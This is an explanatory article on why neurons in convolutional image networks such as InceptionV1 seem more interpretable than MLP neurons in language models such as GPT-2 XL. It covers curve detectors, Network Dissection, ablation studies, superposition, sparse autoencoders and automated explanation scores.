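# Why convolutional image networks seem to have more interpretable neurons than language models

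## Neurons in image networks and language models, and what counts as interpretable

An artificial neural network is made up of many small units called neurons, each of which outputs a single number for a given piece of input. In some networks, people can tell what many of the neurons respond to. Researchers studying InceptionV1, a network Google built in 2014 to sort photographs into a thousand categories, found neurons for curves at a particular angle, for fur, and for the heads of dogs. Such neurons seemed much rarer in language models. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and under 2% of the descriptions fitted well. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) had already asked, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, why neurons that match one clean property of the input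 are common in some models and tasks but very rare in others. Some researchers look for the answer in the design of the networks, some in the difference between pictures and text, and some in the methods for labelling neurons. In 2026, a few argued that the gap had only ever existed in particular models and with particular tools. These answers all depend on what a "neuron" is in each kind of network and what counts as interpretable.

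### A channel and an MLP neuron

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. It passes an image through a series of layers, and each layer turns one stack of maps into another. The first stack is the picture itself, as three maps for red, green and blue. Every map in a later layer comes from one filter, a small block of weights whose shape *Visualizing Weights*, an article on how to display such networks, gives as width by height by number of input channels. The network lays the filter over one spot, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products together with a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. (That last step is the activation function known as ReLU.) Then it moves the filter along and does the same sum with the same weights, until it has covered the whole image. For filter $k$ at position $(i,j)$:

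$$a_k(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_k + \sum_{u,v,c} W_k[u,v,c]\; x_c(i+u,\,j+v)\Big)$$

Here $x_c$ is the $c$-th input map, $u$ and $v$ run over the width and height of the filter, and $b_k$ is the constant. The filter and its map of responses make up a channel, and papers on convolutional networks usually use "neuron" to mean the whole channel. For example, a curve detector is one channel whose map takes high values wherever an arc in the picture bends at a particular angle.

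GPT-2 XL is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector of 1,600 numbers for each token, the residual stream. Each of its 48 blocks changes that vector twice. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP layer processes each token separately through 6,400 hidden units. Those hidden units are the neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the 1,600 numbers, passes it through an activation function $\phi$ (in GPT-2 a smoothed relative of ReLU), and adds a multiple of one fixed vector back to the stream:

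$$a_n(t) = \phi(\mathbf{w}_n \cdot \mathbf{x}_t + b_n), \qquad \text{amount added at token } t:\; a_n(t)\,\mathbf{v}_n$$

The vector $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the residual stream at token $t$ after a rescaling step, and $\mathbf{w}_n$ and $\mathbf{v}_n$ belong to the neuron and stay the same for all text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat an MLP neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", meaning that the text determines only how much of $\mathbf{v}_n$ the neuron adds to the stream. Attention has already mixed information from earlier tokens into $\mathbf{x}_t$, so $a_n(t)$ can depend on anything in the text so far, even though the MLP layer itself processes each token separately.

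Many newer language models compute a neuron's activation by multiplying two weighted sums. One passes through the activation function first and works as a gate. The other can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add its vector or subtract it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) study these gated neurons in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The two signs can have different meanings, and researchers who interpret them separately call each one a pole. There can be up to twice as many poles as neurons.

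Convolutional image networks and transformer language models both apply the same weights at many positions, which is relevant to any argument that weight sharing explains the gap in interpretability. In mixed3b, the last of InceptionV1's five early layers, the network evaluates each of 480 channels on a 28 by 28 grid, so one channel yields 784 numbers per image. Ranking images by how strongly they activate a channel requires reducing these numbers to one, typically the largest or the average. A neuron in GPT-2 XL yields one number per token, up to the model's limit of 1,024 tokens.

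The number of neurons differs far more. The five early layers of InceptionV1 have 1,056 neurons in total, few enough for one person to look at each. GPT-2 XL has 307,200, with 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. Even at a success rate of 1.7%, about 5,200 of these would be interpretable, roughly five times the total number of neurons in those five InceptionV1 layers. GPT-2 XL therefore has many interpretable neurons, and the puzzle is why they make up such a small share of the total.

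### Features, directions and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, whether or not a single neuron corresponds to it. A classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". Gender is a feature of these embeddings, although no single coordinate has to represent it.

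The definition of a feature is loose, as Elhage and colleagues admit. If any function of the input counted, "cat plus car" would be as much a feature as "cat". If only properties that humans can understand counted, the term would exclude any unfamiliar chemistry that a protein-folding network may have learned. They tentatively settle on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they concede that this is slightly circular. The circularity is awkward when comparing neurons, because the definition already assumes that some neuron in some larger network will match each feature.

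If we picture a layer's activations as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, a feature is a direction in that space, and a neuron has one clean meaning when a feature's direction lies along its axis. There is no reason to expect this alignment in word embeddings, because one could multiply every embedding by a random invertible matrix $M$ and the weights that follow by $M^{-1}$, and the model would compute the same thing with different coordinates. An activation function removes this freedom because it acts on each coordinate separately, so mixing the coordinates beforehand changes the result. Axes that a network's design makes special in this way form a privileged basis. The channels of a convolutional network and the neurons of a transformer's MLP layers have one, but the residual stream does not. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but Elhage and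 colleagues stress that they often don't.

Polysemantic neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to several things that appear unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. It also describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. Image networks therefore have polysemantic neurons too, and their difference from language models is one of degree.

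Superposition is a hypothesis about where polysemantic neurons come from. It holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A space with $n$ axes has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a very small network, which squeezes a list of features $\mathbf{x}$ into fewer dimensions and tries to recover it:

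$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

Elhage and colleagues gave a toy network five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the trained network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Fitting in more features than dimensions causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others look slightly active as well. Rare features seldom occur together, so interference does little harm, and the ReLU with a negative constant filters out part of the noise. Feature density, meaning how often a feature is present, thus determines the outcome in this toy network. Elhage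 and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

A neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features A, B, C and D that never occur together, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for either A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, although no two features overlap in direction. Observing a polysemantic neuron doesn't establish superposition, which is only one possible cause.

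The superposition hypothesis led researchers to a tool that bypasses neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ of a layer as a sum of a few directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ out of a large learned dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients $f_i$, so most of them are zero for any given input. Bricken and colleagues took a language model with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons, trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its activation vectors, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features, eight for every neuron. Later work has cast doubt on whether the autoencoders are necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set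 of units as the features of sparse autoencoders.

### Three things that "interpretable" can mean

A neuron is interpretable if a short description captures its behaviour. Researchers have used "behaviour" to mean the inputs that excite the neuron most, its activations over all inputs, or its effect on the rest of the network.

The oldest test is to collect the images or passages that excite a neuron most strongly and try to name what they have in common. This is quick, but people find common themes too easily. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, points out that the method yields plausible themes even for arbitrarily chosen directions. It also cites work on the language model BERT in which annotators read dramatically different meanings into the same direction depending on which collection of text the examples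 came from. A name found this way is a hypothesis, and the review criticizes the field for too often treating such hypotheses as conclusions.

A stricter test is whether the name predicts the activations. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe a neuron and then predict, from the description alone, how strongly the neuron would fire at each token of a text. The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. For image networks, Network Dissection compares the region where a channel responds strongly, meaning above a set threshold, with the region people have labelled with a concept such as "dog". It divides the area the two regions share by the total area they cover, a ratio called intersection over union (IoU). If a channel responds strongly over 100 pixels, the dog covers 150, and 50 pixels belong to both, the IoU is 50/200, or 0.25. An explanation score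 of 0.25 isn't comparable to this, because it depends on how strongly the neuron fires from token to token, whereas IoU ignores differences in strength above the threshold.

Some tests of prediction are harder than others. Tigges and colleagues test separately whether a description lets a judge model tell which passages make a neuron fire, whether it can be used to simulate the activations token by token, and whether it can be used to write new text that excites the neuron. Picking out the right passage from random text is much easier than predicting the activation on each token. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) sets a stricter standard than detection. It requires the neuron to fire on all the strings that refer to the concept and on no others, so misses and false alarms both count against the description.

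Even a perfect prediction of when a neuron fires leaves open what the firing does. OpenAI's announcement of the GPT-2 survey offers the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might be raising the odds that the next word starts with a capital letter, or it might be adding one to a count of sentences, and the explanation score would be the same in either case. To find out, researchers have to look at the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream, or change its activation and watch the output. (For a channel in a convolutional network, they look at the weights with which later filters pick up its map.)

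In practice, a description of when a neuron fires may not explain what the neuron does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on a prompt about a password-cracking program and also on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the token "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, although its inputs alone make it look polysemantic. The automated description of when it activates does not mention John. Conversely, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports that even the most confident descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts in question. Bricken and colleagues count a feature as understood only when they have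 consistent accounts of when it is active and what it does downstream.

A percentage of interpretable neurons means little without the test that produced it. In the GPT-2 XL survey, a little over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, reached an explanation score of 0.8. The share rises to about 1.7% under what Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, calls the project's most generous measure. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Cammarata published in October 2026 at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of poles in the newer model Qwen3-32B have one main job. The difference between 1.7% and 90% does not show a fifty-fold improvement, because the first figure counts neurons using a correlation and the second counts poles using an audit of what each pole is for. Cammarata also says that the 90% changes with the cut-off for weak activations.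 A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds more weakly to sea voyages and steam engines, and whether that makes one job or several depends on how broadly the person counting defines the concept.

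## What was found in image networks

### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The strongest single case for interpretable neurons in an image network is a family of ten curve detectors in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1. Each responds to arcs at a different angle, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Google trained the network only to sort photographs, so nobody designed these neurons or trained for them specifically. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) expected to need a week to understand the family and spent months on it. Their paper, *Curve Detectors*, claims that curves themselves make the neurons fire, rather than something that tends to accompany curves; that the neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; that they have no meaningful second function; and that together they cover every angle.

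The researchers began with feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to make a chosen neuron fire as strongly as possible. Everything in the finished picture is there because it raised the activation, so the picture is evidence of what causes the neuron to fire, not only of what correlates with its firing. For the curve detectors, the method always produced a curve, even with an added term that rewarded varied images. A neuron with two equally strong meanings should have produced something else at least some of the time. However, the method covers only the strongest responses, so a neuron could still respond weakly to something unrelated.

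To check the weaker responses, the team examined how one of the ten neurons, neuron 379, responds to ImageNet, the labelled photographs used to train InceptionV1. The neuron fires in 11% of cases, mostly weakly. The images that activate it most strongly contain curves much like the one in the optimised picture. Weak activations come from arcs that are too flat or slightly rotated. Before the ReLU removes negative values, values near zero come mostly from straight lines, and the most negative come from curves rotated more than 45 degrees away. Many of the top images show clocks, so the researchers also checked whether the neuron detects clocks. Its input is a weighted sum, so multiplying each earlier neuron's activation by its weight gives the earlier neuron's exact contribution. The researchers turned these contributions back into pictures, which showed curves, and so ruled out a clock detector.

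Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images with no curve. When the neuron fired strongly, the image was reliably a curve. Weak activations were harder to judge, and strong ones are so rare that most of the images labelled as curves activated the neuron weakly or not at all. The team didn't publish hit rates because labelling errors would have dominated them. Instead, they weighted each level of activation by its size and frequency. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. When the team traced the contributions, they found faint curves that Cammarata had missed in many of the other images, and they attributed the rest to noise. Still, 55% is modest for such a well-studied neuron, and the figure depends on the labels of one person, who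 began to see afterimages of curves while sorting.

Photographs seldom contain clean curves of a known angle and radius, so the researchers drew their own. Some of these drawings raised a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The colour of a curve and whether it was filled made little difference. The neurons responded less to corners than to arcs, and their response grew as a corner became rounder. Barely visible changes in angle or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations, so "detects curves at this angle" summarises a neuron well but doesn't reliably predict its exact activation on a given image.

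Before turning to drawings, *Curve Detectors* used rotated photographs that excite one detector. As the photograph turns, that detector's activation falls along a bell-shaped curve and the next detector's activation rises. Together, the ten detectors cover most of the circle of orientations, with two large gaps on one side and smaller ones on the opposite side. The paper attributes the gaps partly to "double curve" neurons in the same layer, which respond to arcs at two different angles.

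Except for tracing contributions, these tests treat the neuron as a black box. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined the weights. A curve detector in mixed3b gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, each connected to it by a 5 by 5 grid of weights. If the earlier detector has the same angle, the positive weights in the grid form an arc, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. The later neuron thus adds up evidence of small curves at each point along a larger one. Earlier detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights along the arc, so they suppress the later neuron. Across curve detectors, the whole pattern of weights rotates with the angle. In the next layer, the neurons that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other curved shapes. This account is slightly simplified, because the grids come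 from multiplying two sets of weights and ignoring a ReLU between them. Many smaller weights also remained unexplained.

If this account of the weights is right, someone should be able to write them by hand. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did so in *Curve Circuits*, building a small network whose artificial curve neurons respond to drawn curves much as the natural ones do, across a range of radii and angles. This is strong evidence that they understood the main mechanism. A harder test is to replace the original neurons in InceptionV1 with the handmade ones and check whether the network still classifies photographs, which contain colours and textures that line drawings lack.

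Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in three other convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG19 and a version of ResNet), but they called their evidence that the same features recur across networks anecdotal.

### From edges to heads

The ten curve detectors are about 1% of the neurons in InceptionV1's five early layers. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sorts all 1,056 into families. Most neurons in the first layer respond to an edge at one angle or to a contrast between two colours. They are messier than their counterparts in other networks, possibly because little of the training signal reached the first layer. In the second layer, many neurons respond to an edge regardless of which side is dark or exactly where it lies. In the third layer, about a quarter of the neurons respond to longer lines, and some respond to tiny curves and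 corners. The fourth layer adds neurons that respond to small circles, triangles and areas without colour.

Mixed3b, the fifth layer, has neurons for the boundaries between objects, for fur that parts in a certain direction, and for small heads. The researchers found many of its other neurons frustrating. These seem to be partway to detecting some part of an animal, but they also respond to many other things, and neither a simple shape nor a specific object describes them. So neurons don't become steadily easier to describe with depth, even in the early layers.

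*An Overview of Early Vision* describes the neuron families as a working classification, presenting some with confidence and others only as conveniences. Some neurons were studied for only a few minutes, while others received enough study to fill an article.

### Network Dissection

Examining every neuron in the same way requires an automatic method. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced one in *Network Dissection*, using images that people had already labelled. They merged five labelled collections into a dataset called Broden, which has 1,197 concepts across scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can be labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" at once. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images.

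The method passes every image $\mathbf{x}$ through the network and records the map of activations of each channel $k$. It then sets a threshold $T_k$ for the channel, so that only 0.5% of its activations, over all positions in all images, are higher:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

The map is much coarser than the picture. In the last convolutional layers of VGG-16, for example, a 14 by 14 grid covers an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Network Dissection enlarges the map to the size of the labels, filling in the values between grid points by interpolation, and keeps the pixels that reach the threshold. They form a mask $M_k(\mathbf{x})$, which marks where the channel responds strongly. With $L_c(\mathbf{x})$ as the labelled area for concept $c$, the score is

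$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cap L_c(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cup L_c(\mathbf{x})|}$$

Both sums cover every image in the dataset that has labels of the concept's type, so a few well-matched pictures aren't enough for a high score. The channel gets the label with the highest IoU and counts as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04. This cut-off is lenient, since the shared area need only be just over 4% of the combined area, but Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs gave the same ranking of networks. To compare layers, they counted the different concepts detected, so ten channels that detect dogs count once.

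They checked the labels against human judgement on AlexNet, an early convolutional network trained in this case to recognise 205 kinds of scene. In earlier work, people had written a short description of each unit after seeing the image patches that excited it most. A unit counted as interpretable if new raters agreed with its description. For the interpretable units, raters also judged whether the automatic label described most of the patches. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the study, broke the units down by type:

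| AlexNet layer | Interpretable to raters | Of these: colour or texture | Of these: object, part or scene | Automatic label accepted, among interpretable units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 98 | 26 | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 108 | 137 | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 91 | 158 | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 35 | 151 | 71% |

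The few remaining units responded to materials. Multiplying the two percentages shows that about 22% of all units in the first layer and 54% in the last had both an accepted description and an accepted automatic label.

The figure for conv1 is low partly because Broden has few labels for the patterns that early neurons respond to. Network Dissection was also poorly suited to finding curve detectors, the best-attested neurons in InceptionV1. Broden has no category for shapes, and its makers merged labels that differ only in position, such as left and right, so it has no suitable label for an arc at one angle. *An Overview of Early Vision* notes that Network Dissection found weak matches to whole objects for units in mixed3b that look like curve, boundary or eye detectors. One unit that seemed to respond to whiskers pointing left got the label "cat".

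Zhou and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of five network designs. ResNet had detectors for the most concepts, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. GoogLeNet is also called InceptionV1 and is the network with the most famous neurons. Dividing these counts by the number of units in the layer puts VGG first.

Training mattered as well as design. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. Networks trained without human labels, for instance to solve jigsaw puzzles of photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One trained to colour in grey pictures had almost no colour detectors. When an AlexNet trained on ImageNet was trained further on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept their concept. One of the others changed from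 detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. The concepts that neurons detect therefore depend heavily on the task, even in a fixed design. They also depend on the network's own axes, since randomly rotating one layer's activations removed most of the matches between units and concepts.

A unit can match an object on its strongest 0.5% of activations and still be an unreliable detector of that object. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) took units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had identified as object detectors and tested how well they distinguished images with the object from images without it. The units had poor hit rates and high false-alarm rates, meaning they missed many images with the object and often responded to images without it.

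### Switching units off

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, shifted their focus from what units respond to towards what they do. They studied a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They used a second network to mark the concepts in each image, from a set of 1,825, and kept the top 1% of each unit's activations. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

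One unit, unit 150, responded to aeroplanes. The training labels include airfields, hangars and runways, but not aeroplanes. The researchers tried the unit on ImageNet, which the network was not trained on, and a simple threshold on its activation separated airliners and warplanes from everything else with 85.6% accuracy, counting both groups equally. Its IoU was only 9%. This unit did much better than those in the test by Gale and colleagues, so results for a single well-chosen unit are weak evidence about the rest.

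The researchers then forced chosen units to output zero, without retraining the network, and measured how well it could tell one kind of scene from all the others. Guessing would give 50%. They ranked the units by the damage each did on the training images and measured the effect of removing them on separate images:

| Units switched off in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort or not | All 365 scenes |
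|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All but those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) attributes a 9 to 10% loss of accuracy to the snow unit alone. Other scenes followed the same pattern. Removing a class's top twenty units reduced the average accuracy of telling it apart to 53.0%, close to guessing, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6% on average.

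Overall accuracy would have hidden this, because it fell by less than one point when the network became almost unable to recognise ski resorts. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) had already shown a similar effect with single units. In over half of the cases, removing one unit from the conv5 layer studied made some class lose more than 10% of its accuracy, and in the worst case the loss was 50%.

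These experiments show that the network depends on a small set of units for each kind of scene. They are weaker evidence that the units' labels are right. The researchers chose units by how much damage removing them did, and removing a unit that responded to both snow and something nobody had named could do just as much damage. Units important to many classes did match their concepts better than units important to one class or none, which indirectly links a unit's importance to the accuracy of its label.

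A second experiment in the same study tested the labels more directly, using a network that generates pictures of churches, so that one could look for the named object in the output. Switching off the 20 units that best matched "tree" removed 53.3% of the tree pixels. The buildings stayed, and the network filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 "door" units added doors to buildings, but almost never to trees or the sky. These effects agree with the labels, but nearly half of the tree pixels survived, so other units must also help to draw trees.

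### Neurons with several meanings

Some units that look polysemantic turn out not to be. One in mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b, resembles a curve detector that also responds at two other angles for no obvious reason. Cammarata and colleagues found that the photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans at a slant, so it is better described as a detector of tilted circles. They gave it as an example of how subjective judgements of polysemanticity can be.

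The cat-and-car neuron resisted this kind of explanation. It is unit 55 of mixed4e, a later layer, and it responds to the faces of cats, the fronts of cars and the legs of cats. One might suspect that cat faces and car fronts have some shape in common. Olah and colleagues rejected this in *Zoom In* because feature visualisation produced separate things for the neuron: eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. They concluded that it has several unrelated meanings. (This was the reading in 2020, and researchers returned to the neuron in 2026.)

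They also proposed a reason why such neurons exist, based on a different set of neurons. Mixed4c contains a clean car detector, which takes positive input from wheels in the lower part of its field and from windows in the upper part. The next layer has no clean car detector. Instead, the weights spread the car signal over several neurons that respond mainly to dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them, so the mixture can't be a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues took this as a sign of superposition, which does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. This is a plausible account of one circuit, but they didn't measure how many neurons in the later layers are like this.

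"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes polysemantic neurons as a major obstacle to reading the weights. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, so the method that worked for curve detectors no longer works.

Other networks have such neurons too. The comparison by Zhou and colleagues includes a unit in a GoogLeNet trained on scenes that responds to both white ellipsoids and jets. They counted this as a generalisation of one concept, though a stricter reader might call it two. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) tried to find a test that depends less on the reader's judgement. They looked for channels in a ResNet-50 that matter for two classes of image, then examined which channels in the previous layer cause the response in each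 class. If the causes are similar, the channel probably detects something the classes share, as with two breeds of dog, but if they differ, it probably has two meanings.

Channel 1660 matters for both digital clocks and cauliflowers. The patterns of inputs that activated it for the two classes had a cosine similarity of 0.47, where identical patterns would give 1. Hesse and colleagues split every channel in that layer with a similarity below 0.5 into two, dividing its incoming weights between the new channels. On images of the first class, the first new channel averaged 114% of the original activation and the second −9%. On images of the second class, they averaged −21% and 125%. The two meanings therefore had largely separate inputs, as expected if one channel had been detecting two different things. The test only finds meanings that correspond to different classes, so it misses channels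 that mix two things within one class.

Hesse and colleagues cite several earlier attempts to explain individual polysemantic neurons, including *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020). That paper describes a neuron by a combination of concepts, where Network Dissection gives only the single best match. A combined label can describe a polysemantic neuron accurately, but the neuron remains polysemantic.

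### Curve detectors that no neuron revealed

Even the known family of curve detectors was incomplete. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's five early layers, using eight features per neuron for mixed3b, then repeated the test with drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded at angles where no single neuron did, filling several gaps the earlier study had left.

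The autoencoder split one of the double curve neurons, number 359, into three features. Two responded to single curves at different angles, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a flaw of the autoencoder and trained two more with a heavier penalty on activity. As the penalty rose, the double feature weakened and the two single ones strengthened. This supports the idea that the neuron holds two curve features in superposition, though an autoencoder's results depend on the penalty its designer chooses.

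Similar things happened outside the curve family. A second-layer neuron that *An Overview of Early Vision* could not categorise separated into features for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and edges. A neuron in mixed3b that had seemed to be a boundary detector with a preference for fur on one side separated into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Mixed3b may therefore be hard to interpret partly because it was studied one neuron at a time.

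Gorton presents these as examples and doesn't count how often they occur. The first autoencoders for mixed3b also covered only the branch of the layer with 5 by 5 filters. Later experiments on the whole layer found no feature entirely within that branch. The most concentrated feature had about 80% of its positive weight there, which suggests that the first autoencoders had missed more.

### How much was counted

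Researchers chose most of the well-known neurons because they were well suited to study. Cammarata and colleagues picked curve detectors because they are a small step from the widely accepted edge detectors, curves are easy to draw, and only a few layers separate these neurons from the pixels. None of these reasons applies to a typical neuron deep in the network. After thousands of hours of study, Olah and colleagues wrote in *Zoom In* that the typical neuron is understandable. But this was their impression, not a measured share of neurons, and they allowed that the understandable unit can be a direction across several neurons.

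Network Dissection avoids this selection by scoring every unit in a layer. But its main result is the number of different concepts detected at a lenient threshold, and most of its comparisons between networks use the last convolutional layer, where object detectors are most common. The human check on AlexNet comes closest to a full count of interpretable units. Raters accepted a description for 882 of all 1,376 units in the five convolutional layers, or 64%. They judged each unit by the fifteen images containing the patches that activated it most strongly, so the figure doesn't cover weaker activations, which were hard to label even for a curve detector.

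## What was found in language models

GPT-2 XL has too many neurons for people to study one by one, so Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used another language model to study them for their 2023 survey. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) calls their method the dominant framework for automated interpretability.

### How GPT-4 described the neurons

The team ran GPT-2 XL on tens of thousands of excerpts of text, each 64 tokens long, and recorded how strongly every neuron fired at each token. For each neuron, they showed GPT-4 the excerpts with the strongest activations and asked for a short description. One example, which appears in the overview *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), is a neuron that activates for words related to the military. GPT-4 then made its predictions in a separate step, from the description and the text alone. For predictions $p_t$ and real activations $a_t$, with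 a bar marking an average over all tokens, the explanation score is:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t (p_t - \bar{p})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (p_t - \bar{p})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

Suppose an invented neuron reads five tokens, and GPT-4 makes predictions from two rival descriptions:

| | A | dog | barked | all | night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
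| Predicted from "animals" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "animals and the noises they make" | 0 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The real activations average 3, and the predictions from "animals" average 2. Multiplying the two deviations from the average at each token and adding the products gives 6 + 40 − 6 + 6 + 4 = 50. The squared deviations sum to 56 for the real activations and 80 for the predictions, so the score is $50/\sqrt{56 \times 80} \approx 0.75$. "Barked" lowers the score most, because the neuron fires there and the prediction is zero. The longer description scores 0.99. Doubling every prediction would change neither score, since a correlation measures only whether the two sets of numbers rise and fall together.

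Scores depend heavily on the choice of text. "Random-only" scoring uses five excerpts drawn at random, which is a fair sample of the text the model normally processes. But most neurons fire rarely, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) point out in *Automated Interpretability*, so five random excerpts may give a poor picture of when a neuron is active. "Top-and-random" scoring adds five excerpts that excite the neuron strongly. This guarantees some activity to predict, but it favours descriptions of the strongest activations. It also tends to accept descriptions that are too broad because, as *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) explains, it penalises predictions that are too low more than predictions that are too high.

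The team also had a more demanding test, which measures whether a description captures the neuron's effect on the output. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones, $s(x)$, and compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the original ones, $m(x)$:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}$$

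JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation. The result is 1 if the predicted activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than holding the neuron at its average. Running this test on every neuron would have taken too much compute, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable stand-in. They also checked that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores.

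### The scores

OpenAI reports over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, while *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* puts the number at about 1,700, or 0.6%. The 1.7% figure uses a lower threshold, which requires the description to account for more than half of the variance in activation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.7. The typical neuron scored far below both thresholds, and the average score in layer 10 was 0.147. Scores on random text alone were lower than top-and-random scores, so even 1.7% is a favourable figure.

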